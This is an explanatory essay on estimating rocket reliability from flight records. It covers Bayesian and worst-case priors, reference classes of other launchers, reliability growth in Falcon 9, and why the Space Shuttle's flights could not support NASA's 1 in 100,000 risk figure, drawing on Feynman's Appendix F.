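Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a forecast can depend on the shape of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successes justify a 99 percent chance that the next 46 trials all succeed. They then kept only two facts about that prior, the probability it gives to a failure rate below 1 in a million and to one below 1 in 10,000, and used the worst prior consistent with both. The same forecast then required 46,861 successes, about ten times as many.

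Which prior is worst also depends on the question. With the same 90 percent statement about 1 in 10,000 but only 100 successes, the prior that is worst for the 1 in 1,000 claim gives a mean failure probability of about 1 in 5,500, while the prior that is worst for the mean itself gives about 1 in 2,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that engineers who use the worst-case prior for one question to answer another will err towards optimism while believing they are being careful.

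The method can also account for doubt about whether trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one outcome can influence the next, and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If every trial repeated the result of the one before, a thousand successes would provide no more evidence than one. In such a model, a very long run of successes may even reduce confidence in the system, since correlated outcomes would also explain it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this cannot happen if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults at all. That is plausible for a simple program but hardly for a rocket.

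### After a failure or a redesign

A single failure can make an argument of this kind useless. The statement "p is at most 1 in 10,000" allows p to be zero, and after a failure the worst prior places the whole favourable 90 percent at zero. A system with p equal to zero cannot fail, so the failure rules out that entire 90 percent, and confidence in the statement drops to zero and stays there however many successes follow. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum value for p above zero, reasoning that even perfect software cannot stop a tyre from bursting.

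Salako and Muhammad work out the general case, the chance that the next m trials all succeed. The assessor has to divide the range of p into at least three bands, for example nearly perfect, very good and everything else, and state a belief for each. The forecast may still be limited, because as successes accumulate after a failure, the worst prior consistent with those beliefs concentrates probability at the top edge of the middle band. If that edge is at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 46 more successes can never exceed 95.5 percent, however long the run of successes. A forecast of 99 percent requires an edge below about 1 in 4,600.

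Salako and Muhammad say it is misguided to call such results too conservative, because they show what an assessor's limited beliefs fail to rule out. The results are a fair criticism of vague beliefs, but they describe the system poorly. One failure in 100,000 trials gives an ordinary 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability of about 1 in 21,000, without any prior. An analyst who got zero confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 from the same record should conclude that the stated belief was too vague to use.

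Redesigns raise the opposite problem, which is how much the old flights should count. Zhao and colleagues add a second statement to the first, the engineer's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the original rocket has completed the 19 clean flights in the example above. If the engineer is certain that the redesign is no worse, all 19 count and the new rocket needs no more. At 99 percent certainty, their formula requires 6 clean flights of the new rocket. At 80 percent it requires 50, more than the original needed from scratch, because the only credit the formula gives the new design is for probably being no worse.

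In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give an example where the system stays the same but its operating conditions change, and they include a prior belief about its reliability under both the old and new conditions. With 90 percent confidence that the new conditions are no worse, 1,000 failure-free trials under the old conditions replace only about 120 under the new ones, and the benefit levels off as the number of old trials grows.

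### What a prior can add, and what it can hide

A prior is legitimate when it rests on evidence that existed before the flights and that others can check. Botts lists expert opinion, computer simulation and earlier experiments as common sources. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more demanding one. They would take earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification and find the fraction that proved free of safety faults after long use. An engineer who knows that fraction has a reason to choose a prior probability of 90 percent rather than 60.

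A small prior probability that a rocket can never fail can greatly inflate its forecast reliability. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, discuss assigning some prior probability to a failure probability of exactly zero (p = 0) for records with no failures, an idea they trace to Jeffreys. Suppose a company gives a 10 percent chance that its rocket can never fail and spreads the other 90 percent uniformly over all values of p. After eight successes, the chance that the rocket can never fail rises to 50 percent. The chance that the next 1,000 flights all succeed is also about 50 percent, almost all of it due to the initial 10 percent. The uniform prior alone would give less than 1 percent.

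A prior can also come from a vehicle's predicted reliability. The retired vehicle that Guarro describes was predicted to fail once in 400 flights, but its success rate matches two failures in 39. An analyst who turned the prediction into a Beta(1, 399) prior would give it as much weight as 400 real flights. After those two failures, the analyst would still estimate one failure in 146 flights, although the rocket was failing about once in 20.

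Buyers can protect themselves by asking for the confidence figure before any flights are counted. In the example with 1,000 successes, the engineer was 90 percent confident before the first trial and 96 percent confident after the last. A buyer who starts at 50 percent reaches only 71 percent with the same record. They disagree mostly about the starting figure, and for a new rocket the most obvious evidence for that figure is how other rockets did on their early flights.

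## What the records of other rockets add

A reference class is a set of other rockets whose records an analyst uses to estimate a new rocket's probability of failure. If 10 of the last 100 comparable rockets failed on their first flight, 1 in 10 is a sensible starting estimate for the next one. As of May 2025, *Probability of failure analysis* in the US Code of Federal Regulations required the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights to account for all previous launches of vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances". It is hard to decide which circumstances are similar.

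### Which rockets to count

Starting estimates of reliability are lowest for entirely new designs. Since 1990 such rockets have failed on half of their first flights and 30 percent of their second, according to Seradata's *Analysis and Data*. Of the ten that first flew after 2000, three failed on their first flight, which Seradata takes as a sign that new rockets are getting more reliable. That may be right, but if each of the ten had an even chance of failing, three or fewer would fail about 17 percent of the time. The risk analysts Guikema and Paté-Cornell found in their work on early flights that about 1 in 3 first flights and 1 in 4 second flights failed.

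Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, find a much lower failure rate. They count 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, or about 1 in 10, with a range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. Much of the difference is probably because they include only developers with at least five previous successful launches, and treat a rocket as new if it has a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of boosters. Nine versions of the Atlas 5 therefore count as nine new rockets, although they have much in common.

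Reliability also varies with a rocket's size. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) predicts the success of US national security launches from a history of more than 800 American and European missions. It makes separate predictions for small, medium and heavy rockets because the medium ones have been the most reliable. Only seven of the 11 small rockets in its data succeeded on their first flight.

Another choice is how far back the records should go. An article in The Space Review argues that the first launches of the space age are a poor guide to new rockets, because essentially nobody then knew how to build one that worked. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* reports that most deep-space launch failures happened between 1959 and 1975, which fits this argument.

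Even after choosing which rockets to count, the definition of failure can change the failure rate. Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, examined 795 American orbital flights from 1980 to 2015 and found 52 with launch vehicle errors, or 1 in 15. If only the 31 flights that failed to put their payload in orbit count as failures, the rate is 1 in 26. The other 21 reached the wrong orbit, reached the right one in an unplanned way, or damaged the payload.

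The table below applies five of these classes to Vulcan. Each starting estimate becomes a Beta prior with the weight of ten flights, and Vulcan's own record then updates that prior.

| Reference class | Failures | Starting estimate | After Vulcan's four successes | After its fifth flight failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely new rockets since 1990, first flight | half | 50% | 36% | 40% | Seradata |
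| Entirely new rockets since 2000, first flight | 3 of 10 | 30% | 21% | 27% | Seradata |
| New or modified rockets from experienced developers, first two flights | 15 of 151 | 10% | 7% | 13% | Cross and Vesely |
| All launches by five medium space powers | 51 of 538 | 9% | 7% | 13% | Norris and colleagues |
| All American launches, 1980–2015 | 52 of 795 | 7% | 5% | 11% | Go and colleagues |

(The fourth row comes from Norris, Bettinger and Grile (2025), in *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers*, who studied launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea up to the end of 2023.)

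After five flights the estimates still run from 11 to 40 percent, so the choice of class matters more than anything Vulcan has done so far. A buyer could have chosen a class that made Vulcan look even more reliable. Vulcan's loss was United Launch Alliance's first outright failure, CBS News reports, so a class of the company's earlier rockets would have contained no outright failures, though those rockets had a different design. A narrow class resembles the new rocket more closely in some respects, but it has fewer flights in it, and someone free to choose which similarities count can usually find a class that gives the answer they want.

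### How much weight the class should get

The weight of ten flights used in the table is arbitrary. The right weight depends on how much the rockets in the class differ in reliability. If they all had the same failure probability, 151 launches would be enough to establish that it was around 1 in 10, and five flights of a new rocket would add little. If some were very reliable and others very unreliable, a few flights would be good evidence of which kind the new one was.

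Rockets seem to differ a lot in reliability. In the data from Norris and colleagues, 90.5 percent of all launches succeeded, but only 6 of the 18 rocket families had a success rate above 90 percent. The more reliable families must therefore have made a large share of the launches. A company choosing an untried rocket is in effect picking a family at random, so its odds are worse than the success rate across all launches.

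Cross and Vesely try to tailor the estimate to a particular rocket by combining the failure rates of its parts. Their example is an imaginary rocket with three main engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines. From each kind of part's failure rate on first and second flights, such as 3 failures in 148 upper-stage engines, they calculate a 13.4 percent chance that the first flight fails. This is higher than 1 in 10 because the rocket is more complex than average. If the boosters and upper-stage engines have already flown on other rockets, the estimate drops to 9 percent. The adjustment is sensible, but each part's rate is based on only one to three failures, so most of the added precision is illusory.

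They also estimate how the risk falls as the rocket flies without failing:

| Successful flights so far | Estimated chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 | 1 in 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 1 in 41 |
| 10 | 1 in 75 |

One success halves the estimated risk, which is a large drop for one flight. Updating a Beta prior reproduces the table almost exactly if the prior has the weight of only 1.1 flights. Under that prior, more than a third of new rockets would fail less than once in 1,000 flights, which is better than any rocket has demonstrated. Some data support the initial risk of 1 in 7, but the steep fall afterwards looks much too optimistic.

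Cross and Vesely describe the falling risk as a rocket maturing, but the matching Beta formula assumes that the rocket never changes. Its estimate falls only because each success makes it less likely that the rocket is an unreliable one. The failure rate across a whole class of rockets can also fall without any rocket improving, if owners abandon the worse ones. Suppose half of all new rockets fail 1 time in 50 and half fail 1 time in 4, and owners abandon every rocket of the worse kind after five flights. The failure rate would be 13.5 percent on first flights and 2 percent on sixth flights. A chart of failures by flight number can't distinguish this from real improvement.

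### Reliability growth and the Duane model

Rockets do become more reliable as engineers find faults, usually because something broke, and remove them. This is called reliability growth, and the Aerospace Corporation considers it one of the most significant factors in launch reliability.

The best-known model of it comes from J. T. Duane, who in the 1960s studied equipment used on aircraft. He divided the total operating time, T, by the number of failures so far to get a cumulative mean time between failures, θ. When he plotted θ against T with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell on a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

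θ = θ₀ × (T/T₀)^β

Here θ₀ is the value of θ at some earlier time T₀, and β is the slope of the line. A β of zero means no improvement. Because θ averages over the whole history, it lags behind the current state of the equipment. The number of failures so far is T/θ, which grows in proportion to T^(1−β). The inverse of its growth rate is the current mean time between failures, θ/(1 − β).

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, adapt the law to rockets by counting flights instead of hours. The chance that flight number T fails is

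p = α × T^(−β)

where α is the chance that the first flight fails. They cite an engineering handbook that puts β between 0.3 for a minimally effective improvement programme and 0.6 for the best. They also estimate it at 0.41 for the Space Shuttle and 0.50 for both the Atlas V and the Delta IV. Growth of this kind is slow. At a β of 0.45, halving the failure probability takes between four and five times as many flights as the rocket has already made.

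If p falls over time, the constant-p model errs in two opposite directions. First, counting old failures overstates the present risk. A rocket that starts with a 30 percent failure probability and has a β of 0.45 has an 11 percent failure probability by its tenth flight and 3.8 percent by its hundredth. It would be expected to fail six or seven times in those hundred flights, so an analyst who divided failures by flights would get about 6.5 percent, nearly twice the current risk.

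Second, changes that remove old faults can also make old successes irrelevant. Falcon 9's nineteenth flight broke up in June 2015, probably because a steel strut inside an upper-stage tank snapped at a fifth of its rated load. The same kind of strut had flown on all 18 earlier flights. SpaceX stopped using it and began pull-testing each replacement before installation. After that, both the failure and the 18 successes were less useful for predicting whether a strut would fail on flight 20. A redesign may also introduce new faults. *Guide ELV Probability Failure Analysis*, published by the FAA, the US regulator of commercial launches, has a section on accounting for such changes.

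Constant redesign can completely hide reliability growth. Go and colleagues found that design and process errors occurred at a roughly constant rate from 1980 to 2015. They doubt that the failures were purely random. They think it more likely that the rockets received so many updates that they were effectively different systems, so detecting growth would require tracking one vehicle at a time.

### Falcon 9's record

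Falcon 9 offers the best chance to do that. By 29 November 2026 it had flown 706 times, and Falcon Heavy, which straps three of its first stages together, had flown 14 times. Two Falcon 9s failed in flight, in June 2015 and July 2024. On another flight, in 2012, the main cargo reached the International Space Station but a secondary satellite ended up in too low an orbit. In September 2016, another Falcon 9 exploded on the pad while being fuelled for an engine test. The explosion destroyed its satellite but does not count as a flight. Falcon 9 has therefore had two, three or four failures, depending on the definition. The successes include a launch in February 2026 that released its satellites as planned but whose upper stage then missed the burn meant to bring it down under control. SpaceX grounded the rocket because of the missed burn (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX grounds its Falcon 9 rocket after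 a problem*).

The Falcon 9 failure of July 2024 ended one of the longest runs of success in the history of rocketry, but news outlets disagreed about how long the run was. AmericaSpace reported 325 flights (*Falcon 9 Suffers Anomaly, Breaking 325-Flight String of Successes*, 2024), Neowin 334 (*SpaceX ends streak of 334 flawless flights as Falcon 9 fails*, 2024), NASASpaceflight 335 (2024), and CBS News 344. All four can be right. Falcon 9 flew 325 times between the pad explosion and the 2024 failure. Starting from the in-flight failure of 2015 adds nine flights, and including Falcon Heavy adds ten.

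Using 325 or 344 successes hardly changes the upper limit on the failure rate. On the day before the failure, the 95 percent limit was 0.92 percent with the first count and 0.87 percent with the second. Where the count starts matters more, since the whole record of 353 Falcon 9 flights with one in-flight failure gives 1.3 percent. SpaceX could fairly object to including that earlier failure, because it had since got rid of the struts. A better starting point is the introduction of the current version, Block 5, in May 2018, because that date was set by a design change rather than a failure. Block 5 had flown 297 times without a loss, which gives a limit of 1.0 percent.

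Then SpaceX lost 20 satellites because of a liquid oxygen leak in the upper stage. One failure after such a long run of successes was consistent with all of the limits. SpaceX resumed launches about 15 days later, and the next 352 Falcon 9 flights all succeeded.

### A growth forecast and what happened

Everett and Dezfuli made their forecast when Falcon 9 had 18 successes followed by one failure. (Dezfuli works at NASA, but the paper is not an official NASA position.) They wanted to know when the rocket might meet NASA's requirement of at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew during the climb to orbit. If the capsule's escape system saves the crew in 85 percent of rocket failures, the rocket itself has to be 99.3 percent reliable.

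They used a uniform prior for α and a triangular prior for β, which ran from −0.5 (a rocket that gets worse) to 1 and peaked at 0.45. They then weighted each pair of values by how well it explained the 19 flights in order. Order matters in a growth model, and because the only failure came last, the flights alone fitted best with a rocket that was getting slightly less reliable. The forecast of improvement came from the prior, and so mostly from the records of other rockets.

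The method gave a mean reliability of 93.8 percent for flight 20, rising to 95 percent by flight 40. A uniform prior with a constant p would have given 90.5 percent for flight 20, so assuming growth reduced the estimated risk by about a third. Even if every flight from then on succeeded, which Everett and Dezfuli considered unlikely, the mean would not reach 99.3 percent until flight 129. When they checked the method against the first 19 flights, they found that by flight 8 its estimate would already have implied more confidence than the later record justified.

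The forecast implied a little more than one failure between flights 20 and 40. The pad explosion fell in that period, but no flight failed until number 354, so the unlikely run did happen. From flight 20 to November 2026, Falcon 9 flew 687 times with one failure. That record alone demonstrates a reliability of 99.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, the figure Everett and Dezfuli were looking for, and there have only just been enough flights to demonstrate it. If the pad explosion counts as a failure, the demonstrated reliability is 99.1 percent.

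So the forecast was too pessimistic about Falcon 9, although it was reasonable given the evidence in 2016. It gave the rocket only a 6 percent chance of being more than 99.3 percent reliable by flight 40. The three rockets used to check the prior on β never flew nearly as often as Falcon 9, which launched 165 times in 2025, and SpaceX says its high flight rate helps it identify problems. If the flight rate is an important cause of Falcon 9's reliability, that effect could not have been found in the records of earlier rockets.

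### What a new rocket can borrow

Other rockets' records are most useful when a rocket is new and the only other evidence is its maker's marketing. They are enough to reject a claim that an entirely new rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on its first flight, because no group of new rockets has had a failure rate close to that low. They also justify lowering the estimated chance of failure somewhat as a rocket flies and its engineers fix the problems they find, though by less than Cross and Vesely's table allows.

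The records of other rockets cannot show that a particular rocket is one of the reliable ones. Cross and Vesely warn that a design with a new engine may fail in a way that no earlier rocket could, and the class average does not include that risk. The records also cannot support a claim of higher reliability than those other rockets have demonstrated. Block 5 has probably the strongest record of any launcher, with one failure in 650 flights, yet the 95 percent upper limit on its failure probability is still about 1 in 137. A new rocket that resembled Block 5 in every respect could use the comparison to claim the same limit, but a claim of 1 in 1,000 would need some other kind of evidence.

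## Why about a hundred Shuttle flights could not show airline-like safety

In the 1980s, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttle had then flown only about two dozen times, and no launcher's record can yet support a claim of even 1 in 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, and his essay *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, usually called Appendix F, came out with the commission's 1986 report. He calculated that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He found that working engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100.

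### Where the figure came from

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the number to a safety analysis that NASA's Johnson Space Center published in 1985. NASA planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source, and government rules on nuclear material required an estimate of the accident risk. The analysts went through worksheets and gave each hazard a probability level. They gave a fracture in a booster's casing or joints level 2, which was listed in a separate table as 1 in 100,000, so unlikely that one could assume it would not happen. In January 1986, a booster joint failed and destroyed Challenger.

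Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that 1 in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic". He said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He based the number on engineering judgment about the design, because NASA did not feel it had the statistics. But a design objective is only what the designers were aiming for. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that some people at the agency had begun "to confuse desire with reality".

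In 1969, a NASA task group wrote that the Shuttle should ideally protect its crew and passengers as well as commercial jets did. When the Shuttle first flew, in April 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The same article gives NASA's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, while another official figure was 1 in 100,000. Neither amounts to airline safety, since a vehicle that crashes once in 100,000 flights is 56 times as dangerous per flight as an airliner is today.

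### The record at five points

The table shows the upper limits that the Shuttle's flights alone could support at five points. The last column compares each limit with the recent airline rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights.

| Point in the record | Flights | Losses | 95 percent upper limit | Multiple of the airline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the test flights, 1982 | 4 | 0 | 53% | 3 million |
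| Before Challenger's last flight, 1986 | 24 | 0 | 12% | 660,000 |
| Between the two losses, taken alone | 87 | 0 | 3.4% | 190,000 |
| Before Columbia's last flight, 2003 | 112 | 1 | 4.2% | 230,000 |
| End of the programme, 2011 | 135 | 2 | 4.6% | 260,000 |

(Columbia's last flight was the programme's 113th, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Shuttle’s age wasn’t a factor, experts say*.)

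Airliners crashed more often in the 1980s than they do now, but this hardly affects the comparison. If the airline rate had been 100 times as high, the lowest limit in the table would still have been about 1,900 times higher.

That lowest limit, 3.4 percent, comes from the 87 successful flights between the two disasters. An analyst could argue for counting these flights separately, because NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and making other changes before it flew the Shuttle again. But the loss of Columbia in February 2003 made the count 88 flights with one loss, which raised the limit to 5.3 percent.

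Demonstrating a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The Shuttle made nine flights in 1985, the most in any year, and at that pace 300,000 flights would have taken about 33,000 years. At the 50 flights a year that NASA originally promised, they would still have taken 6,000 years. Demonstrating the airline rate would have taken about 17 million flights.

Once a Shuttle had crashed, the record could also rule out low failure probabilities. The 95 percent lower limit on the failure probability is about 1 in 490 with one loss in 25 flights, and about 1 in 380 with two in 135. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, and the chance of losing two or more in 135 would have been about 1 in a million.

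### Weighing 1 in 100 against 1 in 100,000

The engineers' and managers' figures can also be compared directly, in the same way as the sound and flawed rockets earlier. If the failure probability is 1 in 100, the chance of 24 straight successes is 79 percent. If it is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.98 percent. Dividing one by the other shows how far the record favours the managers:

0.99999²⁴ / 0.99²⁴ = 1.27

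Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should therefore have been 56 percent sure of the managers' figure just before the Challenger launch. Almost five years of successful flights had moved the odds in its favor from 1:1 to 1.27:1.

Then Challenger broke up. A loss on any particular flight is 1,000 times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000, so the odds became 1,000/1.27, or about 790 to 1, in favour of the engineers' 1 in 100. A manager who had been 99 percent sure of 1 in 100,000 before the first flight should now have been 11 percent sure. The odds also favour 1 in 100 over the less extreme figure of 1 in 10,000, by about 79 to 1.

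The next 87 successes lowered the engineers' advantage to about 330 to 1. The loss of Columbia raised it to 330,000 to 1, and after the last flight it was about 260,000 to 1.

Successes alone could have favoured the managers' figure over 1 in 100 by 20 to 1, but only after 299 of them, or 33 years at the 1985 pace. Even then, the record would have favoured 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only about 1.3 to 1. (The engineers' figure has no special status here either. After Challenger, a failure probability of 1 in 25 fitted the record about twice as well as 1 in 100.)

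Anyone who believed the failure probability was 1 in 100,000 after 24 flights must therefore have based that belief almost entirely on something other than the flights. With Laplace's uniform prior, 24 successes give a failure probability of 1 in 26. To get 1 in 100,000 from a Beta prior with one imagined failure, an analyst would have to add 99,975 imagined successes, about 4,000 for every real one.

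With a prior that heavy, even disasters barely change the estimate. It would put the risk at 1 in 50,000 after Challenger, and at 1 in 33,000 after all 135 flights and both losses. A prior with only a hundredth of an imagined failure needs about 1,000 imagined flights to reach the same 1 in 100,000. But it also assigns an 88 percent chance to failure probabilities below one in a billion, and its estimate would have jumped to about 1 in 1,000 after Challenger. Either prior would need some supporting evidence, and Silveira could offer only engineering judgment.

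### Feynman's argument in Appendix F

Feynman drew on a study of all previous rocket flights by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, since the total included early flights, when engineers were still finding design errors. He wrote that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not attainable with the technology of the time. Because the Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, its risk from them was double the rate for one. If each booster failed 1 time in 100, the risk would be about 1 in 50 before counting any other part of the vehicle.

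Ullian had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was about to fall on a city. In a lecture about the investigation, Feynman (1987) recalled that Ullian put the danger at about 1 in 100, high enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials replied that the Shuttle was too safe to need them and gave their figure of 1 in 100,000.

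Feynman then asked about the main engines, which had a longer record than the Shuttle itself because NASA also ran them on test stands. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions by a single engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently finding and fixing faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures, so he used 1 in 500 as the lowest defensible estimate of the risk for the whole mission. Known but unfixed faults would add to that risk.

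This estimate is rough, but it accounts for the engineers' repairs. Simply dividing the three later failures by the 250 engine missions in which they occurred would give 1 in 83 per engine.

Other estimates of the chance of engine failure varied widely. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency's Marshall centre, who reported to that management, put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

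At a briefing at Marshall, Feynman asked three engineers and a manager, Jud Lovingood, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him for his confidence in the engines, he said 100 percent, then "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was 1 in 100,000. After the Columbia disaster, Lovingood, by then retired, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that he believed the Shuttle was "inherently unsafe".

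In Appendix F, Feynman wrote that if the failure probability really were 1 in 100,000, measuring it would take an inordinate number of tests. NASA would see nothing but perfect flights and could conclude only that the probability was likely to be less than one divided by the number of flights so far. After 24 flights, that is about 4 percent. This is an upper limit with roughly 63 percent confidence, so "likely" is a fair description. But if the risk were much higher than 1 in 100,000, a reasonable number of flights would produce troubles, near failures and possibly actual losses.

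Several Shuttle flights had come back with damage to the rubber seals in the booster joints, which the designers had never expected. Feynman's argument takes account of this damage, which a count of successful flights ignores. NASA could therefore have taken his argument as a warning before January 1986, when the count alone favoured neither side.

A flight provides detailed evidence about a vehicle's reliability only if someone collects the data. James Ehl, a NASA safety official, told IEEE Spectrum that people assumed 28 flights had given the agency 28 times as much data, when it had "maybe three or four tests from the first development flights". He said NASA normally certified the components and then stopped taking data. The later flights still showed whether the vehicle came home, but they revealed much less than they could have about how close its parts were to failing.

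### More care and later improvements

NASA officials objected to Ullian's count because the rockets he counted carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Extra care is a good reason to expect fewer failures, and Feynman had allowed for it. But extra care would have to prevent all but one in every 2,000 failures to reduce his figure of 1 in 50 for mature rockets to 1 in 100,000. The officials also cited the history of crewed flight, which Feynman found inconsistent because they had refused to estimate the risk from past launches. That history was also short. From the Mercury programme to the joint mission with the Soviet Union in 1975, NASA launched 31 crews and brought all of them home. Adding the Shuttle's first 24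 flights makes 55, which gives an upper limit of 5.3 percent on the failure rate.

The Johnson analysts had a better defence, which was that the programme had decided early on not to use probability numbers in the Shuttle's design because the testing needed to verify them was impractical. They were right about the testing, as the 33,000 years show. But their own analysis still gave a figure, when this reasoning was a case for giving none.

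The Shuttle changed a great deal over time, so its early flights may make it look worse than it became. Besides the new booster joint, Columbia had second-generation main engines and a modern cockpit by 2003. Everett and Dezfuli's growth model, with their slope of 0.41 for the Shuttle, implies that the risk on the last flight was about a seventh of the risk on the first. At that rate, however, getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would take about 20 million times as many flights as the vehicle had already made.

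The Shuttle's risk may also have risen at times. In 1999, NASA asked an independent team to review its maintenance. In NASA's *Report to Associate Administrator* (2000), the team found that safety processes had eroded, and that major causes included staff cuts and optimism bred by past success. Engineers had repaired some of the engines' liquid oxygen injectors by plugging them with pins. The pins had come loose 19 times without rupturing an engine nozzle, and the programme came to treat the repair as standard. Then, on a flight in 1999, a loose pin ruptured a nozzle, though the crew survived. At 95 percent confidence, the 19 earlier cases showed only that a loose pin had at most a 15 percent chance of causing a rupture.

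### An operational label on a developmental vehicle

President Reagan declared the Shuttle fully operational when its fourth flight landed, on 4 July 1982. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two non-statistical reasons for the early declaration. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which it would not get while the Shuttle was still considered developmental, and Europe's Ariane rocket had begun to compete for commercial satellites. In the board's view, the Shuttle was "in reality still in its early flight-test stage" until the Challenger accident.

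Calling the Shuttle operational affected the crews' means of escape. Early studies had assumed that an operational Shuttle, like an airliner, would not need an escape system. Columbia carried ejection seats for its two pilots on the four test flights, after which NASA deactivated them. Later flights carried at least four people and had no escape system until after Challenger. The seats might not have helped much, since an astronaut who ejected during the climb could have ended up in the boosters' exhaust. Even so, NASA stopped providing for escape after four flights, which were too few to rule out a failure probability of one half.

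The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison with civil or military air transport because the risks of spaceflight are "vastly higher" and the experience with it "vastly lower". It regarded all human spaceflight as a developmental activity, and Spaceflight Now reports that it listed the labeling of the Shuttle as operational among the organizational causes of the accident. The board nevertheless described the Shuttle as "not inherently unsafe" and supported flying it again after repairs and reforms, while urging the country to replace it as soon as possible. That description is hard to reconcile with the many passages in which the report calls the vehicle risky. The board seems to have meant that people could reasonably accept the risk for exploration, not that the risk was small.

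The independent team that reviewed the Shuttle's maintenance had made a similar point three years before the accident. When NASA published the team's findings, it noted that most aircraft become operational only after a test programme of hundreds of flights. The whole Shuttle fleet had only just reached one hundred.

Hundreds of test flights alone would not establish an airliner's safety either. Five hundred flights without a failure give an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the failure rate, about 33,000 times the airline rate. An airliner can carry passengers after so few flights because there is other evidence for its safety. Joe Sutter, a former Boeing design chief who served on the Challenger commission, told the Los Angeles Times that a jetliner has a backup for virtually every part, whereas the failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy a Shuttle. Test pilots can also approach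 an aircraft's limits gradually, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out, while a rocket has to reach orbital speed on its first flight. NASA tested the Shuttle's main parts separately on the ground, relied on analytical models to certify that they would work together, and flew two people on the complete vehicle's first trip to orbit.

The Shuttle's long run of successes also changed how NASA argued about risk. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, said that "112 successful flights", a total that included the flight that killed Challenger's crew, had naturally made people think they were doing something right, Spaceflight Now reported in 2003. He said some people saw a shift at NASA from having to prove that a launch was safe to having to prove that it was unsafe. An engineer with a doubt could hardly prove a launch unsafe by pointing to past flights. And if the true risk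 was 1 in 100, managers who overruled the engineer would still have a 99% chance of seeing the next flight succeed.

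## What engineering models and near failures add

A Shuttle engineer who doubted the boosters in 1985 could not cite a lost vehicle, because every flight had returned. But NASA had test results for many of the Shuttle's parts, which engineers can combine in a model to estimate how often a whole vehicle will fail. It also had boosters that had returned from successful flights with damaged seals, and the damage was evidence of how close those flights had come to failing.

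### Estimating a loss that has not happened

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the chains of events that could destroy the vehicle, called accident sequences. They estimate the probability of each step from tests, similar equipment or expert judgment, multiply the probabilities within each sequence, and add the results. NASA generally uses the method for unlikely but severe events on which it has few statistics.

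Suppose a rocket has a fuel valve that sticks on 1 flight in 200, and a backup valve that fails 1 time in 20 when it is needed. The chance of losing the rocket this way is

1/200 × 1/20 = 1/4,000

If the only other danger is a burst engine, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the total is

1/4,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/800

By the rule of three, demonstrating the 1 in 4,000 figure by flying whole rockets would take about 12,000 flights without a failure. Engineers could support the two valve figures in a workshop with 600 failure-free trials of the main valve and 60 of the backup.

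The multiplication is valid only if the backup fails 1 time in 20 on flights where the main valve has already stuck. If cold weather stiffens both valves, the backup might fail on half of those flights, making the chance of the sequence 1 in 400. Sixty trials in a warm workshop would not reveal the effect of cold.

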